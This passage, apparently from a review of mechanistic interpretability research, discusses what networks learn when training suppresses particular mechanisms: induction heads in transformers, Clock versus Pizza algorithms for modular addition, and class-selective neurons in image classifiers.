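Aoyama and Wilcox doubt that they suppressed the whole transition. Induction heads and syntactic attention are two well-documented signs of it, but other changes may still have occurred. The syntactic penalty generally improved the models' fit to human reading times, while the copying penalty had mixed effects, and the fit still declined in several penalised models. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that the models may still have had abilities that normally develop after the transition, such as memorisation.

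### Clamping parts of the circuit

Singh and colleagues used clamps mainly to supply working parts of the circuit, which shows how the remaining parts depend on them. Their two-layer, attention-only network received two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. After "A 0 B 1 A", the right answer is 0. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network could not memorise them. During training, accuracy first stalled at about 50%, because the network had learned to answer with one of the two labels shown, but not how to tell which was correct. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99%.

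The clamps fixed different parts of the circuit in their finished form from the first step, leaving the network to learn the rest.

| Parts supplied | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole first layer | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
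| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts interact: the first layer's tagging of each token with its predecessor, matching query to key, and copying the label to the output. The network learns each one quickly once the other two exist.

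A small calculation shows why. Suppose a network must learn three numbers a, b and c whose product is 1, with the loss ½(1 − abc)². The gradient for a is −(1 − abc)bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this gradient is about −0.01. If a still starts at 0.1 but a clamp holds b and c at 1, the gradient is −0.9, so a initially learns about 90 times as fast.

An intervention that blocks one of the induction circuit's three parts also removes most of the gradient that would train the other two. A suppressed network may therefore lack a previous-token head even if the intervention blocked a different part of the circuit. Any substitute mechanism with several interdependent parts may also go through a long plateau before it improves the loss.

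### When one head replaces another

Any one of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task alone, so the network did not depend on a particular head. The first layer was also redundant, with three previous-token heads that could each support at least one of the strongest induction heads. Blocking a single head in such a network mostly tests whether the network has another copy of the same mechanism.

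Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether the extra heads develop to correct the first one's mistakes. The strongest head, working alone, failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. The other heads tended to do worse on those sequences than they did overall, and one head's accuracy fell from 65% to 56%. This suggests that the sequences were simply harder, since heads that had specialised in them should have done unusually well. But when the experimenters gave each head perfect attention, so that only copying errors remained, the strongest head was relatively poor at copying two of the five labels, and two later heads almost never got those labels wrong.

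Singh and colleagues fixed how one second-layer head divided its attention between the right label and the wrong one, and left the other heads free. When the head attended to both equally, it carried no useful information, and the other heads formed the ordinary circuit after the usual delay. When it attended only to the wrong label, the network smoothly learned a different mechanism, which copied both labels and subtracted the wrong one. For example, if other parts of the network add 1 to the scores of labels 0 and 1, and the fixed head subtracts 1 from label 1, label 0 has the higher score.

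This "anti-induction" is a new mechanism, since it did not arise in ordinary training with five labels, although it sometimes did with two. However, it replaces only part of the circuit. The clamp had already done the matching, because attending only to the wrong label reveals the right one, so the network only had to learn a new way to use that information.

### Blocking directions of learning

Honarvar blocked directions in which the weights move during training, without targeting any particular head or attention pattern. Honarvar first trained a network normally for 10,000 steps, recording its weights every 10 steps. A standard matrix decomposition then gave the main directions of movement, or modes, which Honarvar ranked by how much each had changed the network's output. Honarvar then trained again from the same initial weights, removing the part of every gradient that pointed along the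 leading modes. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the blocked direction is (1, 0), the remaining gradient is (0, 4), so the weights never move along the first axis.

Each sequence had six tokens: a marker, an anchor token, its target, two fillers, and the anchor again. The network had to predict the target. Honarvar trained on 864 sequences and tested on 216 others, with five seeds. One set of controls blocked modes that involved a similar amount of movement but had less effect on the output. Another shuffled the leading modes' entries within each block of weights, so that different weights moved together. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

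| Blocked directions | Number blocked | Step 7,000 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95.7 | 99.4 |
| Leading modes | 1 | 29.8 | 34.6 |
| Leading modes | 3 | 21.5 | 35.6 |
| Leading modes | 5 | 38.6 | 48.3 |
| Modes with similar movement | 1 | 89.1 | 93.2 |
| Modes with similar movement | 3 | 86.1 | 93.7 |
| Modes with similar movement | 5 | 87.0 | 98.0 |
| Shuffled leading modes | 1, 3 or 5 | 95.7 to 96.0 | 99.5 |

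Blocking even one leading mode severely hurt performance. Networks with one or three modes blocked ended up scoring about 33%, which is what they would get by choosing at random among the three tokens in the sequence other than the anchor and the marker. The controls make it unlikely that just any restriction on the gradient would have had the same effect. Blocking five modes did less damage than blocking one, so the damage did not always increase with the number of modes blocked.

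The networks were still improving when the runs stopped at step 10,000, and Honarvar points out that they might eventually have recovered. Each network has 13,472 weights, so blocking one direction leaves 13,471 others. The block seems more likely to have removed the fastest path to a solution than to have removed every solution.

The experiment also provides little evidence about induction heads, despite the name of the task. Honarvar's network has only one layer, so it cannot form the two-step circuit, but it still reached 99.4% without suppression. The task is small enough to allow other solutions, because the first anchor can appear in only three positions and the training data includes all 30 pairs of anchor and target. Honarvar did not trace the modes to particular heads or circuits, so it is unknown which mechanism the suppression delayed or prevented.

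### Reweighting the training data

Another way to suppress induction is to change how much each token counts towards the training loss. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used an ordinary two-layer model with 3 million parameters to identify the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit. They then trained models from scratch with those tokens weighted 0, 1, 2 or 4. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form in four seeds, and previous-token heads were also weaker. This fits the finding that the parts of the circuit depend on one another during learning.

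The only evidence about capability is the loss on ordinary text, with one seed for each weighting. The model with a weight of 0 had the highest loss, and the gap opened around the time the circuit normally forms. Some increase was almost inevitable because the test included the tokens that the model had not learned to predict. Other components might have partly compensated, but an overall average cannot show this.

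An average can also hide how much copying a model has lost, because induction makes some predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues found that models became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* once induction heads had formed, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier. A model without induction heads avoids such mistakes, which offsets some of what it loses on real repeats.

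Wang and Murfet found that the intervention also changed how the model's heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Separate scores for repeated sequences, other tokens and few-shot tasks would show what the model could still do after the intervention.

### Necessity, size and training time

The clearest but narrowest case of necessity is that a standard one-layer model cannot build the two-step circuit, however long it trains. The smeared-key models show that in-context learning is still possible without a second layer if the model gets information about the preceding token another way. Honarvar's network shows that one layer can be enough for a small version of the task.

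Short training could explain Honarvar's result, since the suppressed runs ended soon after the ordinary ones had learned the task. It does not explain the effect of the copying penalty well, because Aoyama and Wilcox trained their models for about 150 times as many tokens as the ordinary model needed to form induction heads, and prefix matching never recovered. However, the penalty opposed the most direct way of copying throughout that training. Removing the penalty late in training would show whether the models had lost the ability to learn induction or were only prevented from using it.

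The effect of size is harder to judge, because nobody has applied the same intervention to small and large models. Aoyama and Wilcox lacked the resources to train larger ones. The contrast with HAPAX suggests that small networks have fewer alternatives, but it partly reflects a difference in tests. On the token-loss difference, the measure closest to the one Aoyama and Wilcox used, the models of Şahin and colleagues also did badly. Those models could still do abstractive few-shot tasks, which the experiments on small networks did not test. The small networks may have failed because they were too small to learn another mechanism, or because the tests measured copying itself, for which a larger network had no adequate substitute either.

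## Modular addition learned with and without ordinary attention

Researchers can only loosely describe the alternatives that suppressed language models learn, but they can write the computation for modular addition as a formula. In addition modulo p, a sum that reaches p starts again from 0, as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. A network receives two numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and outputs a logit (score) for every possible answer c.

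In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed the architecture of small transformers so that their attention weights no longer depended on the input. Many of these networks still added every unseen pair of numbers correctly, apparently by a different method from the one already known. Later papers dispute whether the two methods differ.

### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer with ordinary attention adds modulo 113. The network represents each number as an angle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and the network stores it as the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), a point on a circle. To add two angles, it relies on two identities:

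cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

To score an answer c, it multiplies the first result by cos(wc), the second by sin(wc), and adds them:

cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Wrapping around requires no separate step, because adding p to a sum rotates its angle by a whole number of full turns.

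The network scored each possible answer by adding up cosine waves at five frequencies. The waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. A weighted sum of the five accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Ablating these frequencies reduced performance to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved it.

The identities require multiplying a term that depends on a by a term that depends on b. Attention can compute these products because a head multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input.

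### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues used p = 59 and a one-layer transformer with four heads and 128-dimensional vectors. They trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs and tested on the rest. In the constant-attention version, every attention weight is fixed at 1. The heads still move information between positions, but they can only add the two numbers' vectors, not multiply them.

The average of two points on a circle is the point halfway between them. The standard formulas for adding cosines and sines give its position:

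½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint therefore encodes half the angle of the sum, which leaves two possible directions for each answer. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 1 and 7 + 7 both give 2, but the first midpoint is at 1 o'clock and the second at 7 o'clock. The midpoints for any one answer lie along a line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm.

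Absolute values remove the ambiguity, and an MLP layer can compute them easily. Its units replace negative values with 0, so two units that receive x and −x together give |x|. One way to double the half-angle t = w(a + b)/2 uses the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

which is never off by more than about 0.17. The same trick with shifted angles gives sin 2t. Both results are scaled by the midpoint's distance from the centre, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Multiplying by cos(wc) and sin(wc) and adding, as in the Clock algorithm, gives the Pizza logit:

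|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock formula multiplied by a factor that depends only on the difference between a and b.

Trained networks use more terms than this. Zhong and colleagues traced the weights of a related network without attention and found 44 hidden units serving a single circle. The units' combined output closely followed a cosine of the doubled angle. For the transformers, they confirmed the doubling by running the MLP layer on every possible input, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this does not explain how the layer's neurons produce it.

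### Why one frequency is not enough

Suppose p = 59, a = 30 and b = 1, so the right answer is 31. At frequency 1, the two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre. The Pizza factor is |cos(29π/59)|, or about 0.03, and the right answer scores only 0.00015 higher than 32. At frequency 2, the factor is |cos(58π/59)|, or about 1.00, and the difference is 0.023, about 150 times as large.

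Frequency 2 also gives a weak signal for some pairs. For numbers 15 apart, its factor is about 0.03, but the factor at frequency 1 is 0.70. A network that adds the two logits therefore has a usable signal in both cases.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle in a trained network's embeddings. With constant attention, accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between a and b. Keeping three circles gave 91.4%, although a footnote gives 99.7% for what appear to be the same three. With ordinary attention, accuracy with a single circle did not depend on the difference, and three circles gave 100%.

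The constant-attention network also contained three weaker circles, arranged to work best on the pairs where the main circles fail. By the end of training they contributed little, and on their own they reached only 16.7% accuracy. They may have mattered more earlier, since removing such a circle in one run after 600 passes through the data lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. The proposed explanation is that weight decay, which shrinks weights throughout training, later removed most of their influence.

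### Telling equally accurate networks apart

Both kinds of network can be perfectly accurate, so Zhong and colleagues compared how their logits respond to the inputs. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether a small change to the vector for a affects a logit in the same way as the same change to the vector for b. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two vectors, so a score of 1 means the gradients always point in the same direction. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the ordinary one 0.33.

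*Distance irrelevance* is the average standard deviation of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by that logit's standard deviation over all pairs. A Pizza network should score low, because its logit for the right answer depends mainly on the difference. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

Symmetric gradients are weak evidence for the Pizza algorithm in particular. A constant-attention layer passes on little besides the sum of the two vectors, so its gradients are nearly symmetric whatever the later layers do. A better test is how well each formula predicts the logits. When one circle was isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula fits even a Pizza network fairly well because the two formulas share a factor.

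### How often each algorithm appears

To find where one algorithm gives way to the other, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention. They replaced each attention weight m with

αm + (1 − α)

where α, the attention rate, is 0 for constant attention and 1 for ordinary attention. They then trained many networks with α drawn at random. At a width of 128, Pizza networks predominated at low rates and Clock networks at high rates, with a clear transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher rate. Their explanation is that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, whose weights remain single numbers. Some networks fell between the two types, possibly because some of their circles worked one way and some the other.

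These results do not show what share of ordinary networks use each algorithm. Most of the runs had mixed attention, and Zhong and colleagues plotted them instead of reporting totals for Clock and Pizza. They also excluded every run that scored below 100% accuracy on unseen pairs. Most runs passed, but without failure rates for each attention type, it is unclear whether constant attention made the task harder to learn.

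Many successful networks fit neither description. Only 34.31% of one-layer networks with perfect accuracy had clearly circular embeddings, compared with 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained.

At a width of 128, the Pizza algorithm takes over when the network loses input-dependent attention, but it can also arise in a wider network that keeps it. Zhong and colleagues trained networks of width 1,024 with fully ordinary attention and, after several attempts, got one with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which meets their definition of a Pizza. Constant attention may therefore have changed which of two available solutions the network learned, rather than creating a new one.

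### The case for a single algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a method resembling the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to solve a modular problem in parts. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only 10 is in both sets. Similarly, each frequency in a network gives higher scores to candidates near the crests of its wave, and the right answer is the one that scores highly on all the frequencies.

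They trained networks with ordinary attention, constant attention and no attention, under many settings. In the first MLP layer of all three, the input to most neurons was close to

cos(2πfa/p + φ) + cos(2πfb/p + ψ)

where f is the neuron's frequency and φ and ψ are fixed shifts. This is a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy intact.

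The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p in all three architectures. McCracken and colleagues also prove that a few random frequencies are usually enough to single out the right answer. For p = 59, their bound implies that with four frequencies, the right answer has at least a 50% chance of beating every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, the bound implies that eight frequencies are enough for the same result. But the proof assumes that answers are scored with the Clock formula, so it doesn't cover the input pairs on which Pizza networks are weak.

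This argument is compatible with a real difference between the circuits. McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that use the same search method with different data structures.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that networks with constant and ordinary attention compute the sum in essentially the same way, and that the pure Clock does not arise in practice. Their evidence is the shape that the inputs to the first MLP layer form across all pairs of numbers. For one frequency, a pure Clock should produce a circle, because every sum lies at the same distance from the centre, while a Pizza should produce a filled disc, because midpoints can lie at any distance. They found discs in both kinds of network, including one Clock and one Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published.

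They then trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the networks with ordinary and constant attention differed by 0.03. Each differed by 0.17 to 0.20 from a network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. That network preserved both angles, so its inputs formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They also counted the holes in these shapes over 100 seeds for each model, and the results were nearly the same for the two kinds of attention.

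Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the Clock can't occur if every first-layer neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b and the shifts meet certain conditions. The proof relies heavily on this assumption, which already excludes the products that a Clock needs. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the assumption describes real neurons. The researchers report exceptions in ordinary-attention networks, where some neurons also respond to a wave in a + b, which multiplying the two inputs produces. They conclude that attention acts as a weak non-linearity.

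Their check of Zhong and colleagues' two measures is also less decisive than their summary suggests. The scores for the two architectures overlap, so neither measure classifies every network correctly. But their text describes the architectures as very close on all metrics, although the distributions of gradient symmetricity differed by 0.78, which their table labels a very strong difference. A shared disc also does not explain why the ordinary network's accuracy on an isolated circle was independent of the difference between a and b.

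Most plausibly, ordinary-attention networks start from much the same geometry as Pizza networks but add some multiplication through attention. The intermediate networks that Zhong and colleagues found at mixed attention rates also suggest that the two types differ in degree. If this is right, the word "Clock" fits the ordinary networks' outputs better than their first layer.

### When two mechanisms count as the same

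In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three transformers of the same architecture on addition modulo 53, each with a different seed. All three learned to add by rotation, but at different frequencies. If different frequencies counted as different mechanisms, almost every new seed would produce a new mechanism, even with nothing suppressed.

The number of frequencies a network uses can also grow during training. One is enough in principle, but with continued weight decay Schiffman's networks used more and more, approaching the maximum of 26. About the same number of dimensions remained sufficient for the task, but the number an experimenter had to remove to destroy performance rose sharply. An ablation of fixed size would therefore do less damage later in training, even though the network still performed addition by rotation.

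Whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how finely one describes it.

| Level of description | Two ordinary runs | Ordinary and constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | Same | Same |
| Combining several frequencies | Same | Same |
| Working out the sum's angle at one frequency | Usually similar | Disputed |
| Particular frequencies and neurons | Different | Different |

Sun and Toneva (2026) argue in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that a definition of equivalence has to specify a level of abstraction. At a given level, two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test this without knowing either explanation, they alter parts of each network that do not affect the task, which produces variants that should share its mechanism. They then check whether each network's internal representations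 are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. If they can't tell the two networks apart this way, the equivalence score is close to 1.

Sun and Toneva tried the test on networks built to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list and two counted its entries, and all the networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of different sorting designs scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting and a counting design scored 0.01. The test separated the two broad strategies and detected smaller differences among the sorting designs. They did not apply it to modular addition, where it could show whether Clock and Pizza networks differ more than two Clock networks do.

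### Components that change while the algorithm stays

Language models can also replace components during ordinary training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to identify the indirect object, which is the name mentioned only once. In the model with 160 million parameters, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens. At about 30 billion tokens it abruptly stopped acting as one, and other heads took its place while performance remained stable.

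Tigges and colleagues also checked whether the algorithm had changed. They first worked out its steps in the finished model, which were detecting the repeated name, steering attention away from it, and favouring the other name. At each checkpoint, they then measured how much of each step's effect came from the expected types of head. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift much when individual heads changed roles. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, for instance by backup heads, may keep performance stable, but they did not test this.

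A suppressed network that lacks a particular head may therefore still use the usual algorithm. The evidence covers one model family and simple tasks, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks might allow more varied algorithms. They also applied their measures only to checkpoints that already had all the expected types of head.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a different arrangement earlier in training. At step 2,000, a Pythia model of the same size chose the correct name over the repeated one only 31.7% of the time, well below chance. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, while the head that later suppresses it had barely developed. Disrupting the model's internal state at the second mention of that name raised the correct name's lead by 0.92 logits at this stage, but lowered it by 4.13 in the finished model. Accuracy also dipped below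 chance in nine further training runs.

Modular addition gives a similar reason to examine earlier checkpoints. Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with ordinary attention, but it gradually disappeared. Comparing constant-attention networks only with the finished version of that network would have made it look as if ordinary training never produces the Pizza algorithm.

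## Class-selective neurons suppressed in image classifiers

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as cats or trucks. Some of its neurons respond mainly to one category, and researchers have often tried to explain networks by describing these *class-selective* neurons. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) penalised class selectivity throughout training. Accuracy hardly fell, and in some networks it rose. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), including Leavitt and Morcos, investigated why networks learn selective neurons that seem unnecessary. They found that a much stronger penalty impaired networks if applied from the very start of training, but did little harm if it began slightly later.

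### Measuring selectivity

These classifiers are convolutional networks, in which each layer applies a set of small filters at every position in the picture. Both studies treat each filter as one neuron, or unit, and average its activation over all positions to get its response to a picture. The *selectivity index* compares the unit's average response to its favourite class, μ_max, with its average response to all the other classes, μ_rest:

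selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Responses can't be negative here, so the index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. If a unit averages 0.9 on cats and 0.3 on everything else, its index is (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5.

A unit with a low index can still carry information about classes. A unit that responds equally to five of ten classes and never to the other five divides the pictures perfectly into two groups, but its index is only 0.38. Adding a positive constant to a unit's responses also lowers the index. A unit that averages 5.9 on cats and 5.3 on everything else has an index of 0.05, although a later layer could subtract the constant and recover the same signal.

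Interest in selective units comes partly from neuroscience, where recording from single neurons was long the standard method. It also comes from striking examples in AI, such as a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Leavitt and Morcos describe conflicting evidence from ablation experiments about what selective units contribute. In some experiments, selectivity was unrelated to a network's accuracy on new pictures or was associated with lower accuracy. In another, removing selective units lowered accuracy on particular classes and raised it on others. Researchers who removed many units together concluded that selectivity helps.

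None of these experiments could show whether a network needs to learn selective units. The review *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that common training techniques such as dropout reduce selectivity without reducing performance. But those techniques also change many other things about a network, so Leavitt and Morcos set out to control selectivity directly.

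### The penalty and its effect on accuracy

The loss in their experiments is

L − αS

where L is the ordinary classification loss and S is the selectivity index, averaged over the units in each hidden layer and then over layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it, so α = −1 corresponds to a penalty coefficient λ of 1. The penalty leaves out the output layer, whose units have to respond to particular classes.

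Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR10, which has ten. In a ResNet, blocks of layers add their output to their input, much as transformer layers add to the residual stream. They ran each setting with 20 seeds. The table shows how much the penalty reduced average selectivity and how accuracy on unseen pictures changed.

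| Network | Ordinary index | Penalised index | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 |

ResNet18 did best at α = −1, where its accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. At penalties stronger than α = −3.5, the class selectivity index dropped below about 0.10 and accuracy fell increasingly below its ordinary level. The published version of the paper (Leavitt and Morcos, 2021) added ResNet50, whose accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose by more than one percentage point.

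The penalty also lowered a second measure of selectivity, the share of a unit's most activating pictures that belong to a single class. Adding a constant to the unit's responses would not change this measure, so the penalty must have done more than that. Leavitt and Morcos then penalised a different quantity, the gap between a unit's response to the class that activates it most and its response to the rest, divided by the spread of its responses. Accuracy again fell only modestly, but it did not rise in ResNet18 as it had under the first penalty. The evidence that most selectivity is unnecessary is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is harmful.

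Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, even at the smallest strength tested, α = 0.1. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos found that units becoming inactive, either permanently or on most pictures, did not explain the loss. Ordinary training thus seems to produce about as much selectivity as these networks can have without losing accuracy.

The effect also depended on the layer. Penalising only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little or no difference to ResNet20. Penalising only the last three improved ResNet18 by less than half a point at best and made ResNet20 worse. One would expect this if a network can represent pictures in many ways early on but has to separate the classes by the end.

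In a post about the research, Meta AI (2020) argued that if networks without "cat neurons" can recognise cats equally well, researchers should not focus on cat neurons to understand networks. This does not quite follow, because a network that has cat neurons may still use them, even if another network can be trained to do the task without them.

### Whether selectivity moved into combinations of neurons

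A penalty on the selectivity of single units could still leave highly selective signals in combinations of units. Suppose a network distinguishes only cats, dogs, cars and ships. One unit responds with 1 to cats and dogs, another to cats and cars, and a third to cats and ships, and each responds with 0 to everything else. Each unit has a selectivity index of 0.5. Their responses sum to 3 for cats and 1 for every other class, so subtracting 1 gives a signal that responds only to cats and has an index of 1. If a network satisfied the penalty this way, selectivity would be only partly suppressed.

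Leavitt and Morcos looked for such hidden selectivity with two tests. One used canonical correlation analysis, which can measure the distance between two networks' representations while ignoring any reversible linear mixing of units. The penalised networks were further from ordinary networks than from one another at every penalty strength in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet18, and the difference grew with the penalty. If the penalised networks had only mixed the usual signals, the two distances should have been about equal.

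However, that comparison omits the distances between pairs of ordinary networks. These are needed as a baseline because ordinary networks may vary more from seed to seed than penalised ones do, and this alone could put them further from the penalised networks.

In the other test, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the hidden signals directly. For each layer, they used one set of pictures to find the perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity, then measured selectivity along those directions on another set. Each direction is a weighted combination of units, like the sum in the example above. Selectivity along these directions fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty did not merely move selectivity from single units into combinations of them.

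But some selectivity did remain in combinations of units. The best-case value was always higher than the single-unit value, and in the last two convolutional layers it stayed about the same at every penalty strength. Some selectivity must remain near the end of any accurate classifier, because the output layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the units before it. A few very selective directions could also exist without raising the average much. In a layer of 500 units, ten perfectly selective directions would add only 0.02. Neither test covers nonlinear combinations.

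The penalised networks probably kept their accuracy because ordinary networks have more selectivity than they need and because patterns across many units can represent the classes instead. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that correlations between units may help to separate the classes, but nobody has traced the computation. Ordinary networks may use similar patterns alongside their selective units, so there is no firm evidence that the penalised networks use a new mechanism.

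### Accuracy on altered pictures

Networks that are equally accurate on ordinary test pictures can differ in accuracy on other pictures. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used the same penalty in a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, which tested networks on pictures degraded by effects such as noise and blur. At α = −2, ResNet18's average accuracy on these pictures rose from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 types of damage. ResNet50 gained on 14 of the 15.

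The penalised networks were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which an attacker uses a network's gradients to find small changes to a picture that make the network misclassify it. Units in the penalised networks responded to changes in the input more consistently from picture to picture, which Leavitt and Morcos think makes the networks easier to attack. Training networks to resist such attacks also raised their selectivity. Selectivity may therefore help networks resist attacks even if it is unnecessary for recognising ordinary pictures.

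### Suppression from the start of training

Ranadive and colleagues used ResNet50 and the full ImageNet dataset, which is much larger than Tiny ImageNet. The network has four main groups of layers, called modules. In ordinary training, selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). It then fell within a few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last one.

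Ablations at different epochs suggested that the early peak in class selectivity had a function. In the first and third modules, removing the most selective units did more damage in early epochs than later. Even at the peak, though, removing randomly chosen units did more damage than removing the selective ones. The selective units mattered more than random ones only in the last module.

The researchers then penalised selectivity in the first three modules with α = −20 and varied when the penalty applied. They used five seeds for the main comparison.

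| When the penalty applied | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onwards | Much lower, with no full recovery by epoch 60 |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | Similar |
| For the first four epochs only | Lower at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |

Epoch 0 is the untrained network, with random initial weights. Ranadive and colleagues show the accuracies only as curves, so the exact size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain. It occurred on both training and unseen images, so the network had trouble learning the task itself, not just applying it to new images. ResNet18 and ResNet34 also did worse when the penalty was applied from epoch 0 than from epoch 5.

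Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons in the early and middle layers are needed during a critical period at the start of training and are vestigial afterwards. They suggest that the network at first behaves almost like a single linear layer, so later layers can pass on crude class signals from earlier ones. As evidence, they found that representations in early and late layers were much more alike in the first few epochs than later. They did not test whether passing on these signals is why selectivity is useful early in training.

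### How both results can hold

The main difference between the studies is the strength of the penalty. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of about 6.9. With an average selectivity index of 0.3, a penalty at α = −20 adds 6, so early in training it can count almost as much as the task loss. At α = −1 it adds only 0.3. Ranadive and colleagues found that applying the penalty from epoch 0 made little difference at α = −1, did some harm at −5, and did much more at −10 and −20. Leavitt and Morcos saw their gains in ResNet18 with α between −0.1 and −2.5, a range where the later results would not lead us to expect serious harm.

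The values of α are not exactly comparable, because the two studies averaged the index over different sets of layers. Leavitt and Morcos penalised every hidden layer, including the late ones where selectivity matters most. Ranadive and colleagues left out the last module, which helps explain why their networks tolerated α = −20 after the first epoch.

Timing seems to matter mainly when the penalty is strong. In one control, Leavitt and Morcos raised the penalty gradually over the first five epochs, to strengths up to α = −5, and the results were much the same as with a constant penalty. Their main experiments went as far as α = −100, and the strongest penalties severely reduced accuracy. But those penalties applied throughout training, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy came from penalizing the network at the start of training.

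Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity from the first training step in ResNet20 on CIFAR10 and brought the final index close to zero, but accuracy fell by only about two points. If that network did without early selectivity, then early selectivity can't be essential to image classification in general. It may be needed only for harder tasks with more classes, or the CIFAR10 networks may have had a brief early peak in selectivity despite the penalty. Recording selectivity during the first epoch would show which explanation is right.

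The evidence for a critical period is also weaker than it first appears. A network penalised for the first four epochs missed the usual early peak but recovered once the penalty stopped. As in the BERT experiments, the effect depended on when the penalty applied, but here missing the early stage did no permanent damage. Only a penalty that began at epoch 0 and never stopped did lasting harm. Either one unpenalised epoch at the start or a longer unpenalised stretch later was enough to prevent it. A useful further experiment would penalise selectivity from the start, lift the penalty for a single later epoch and then restore it. If accuracy recovered, that would show that the network needs a period without the penalty, but not specifically the first epoch.

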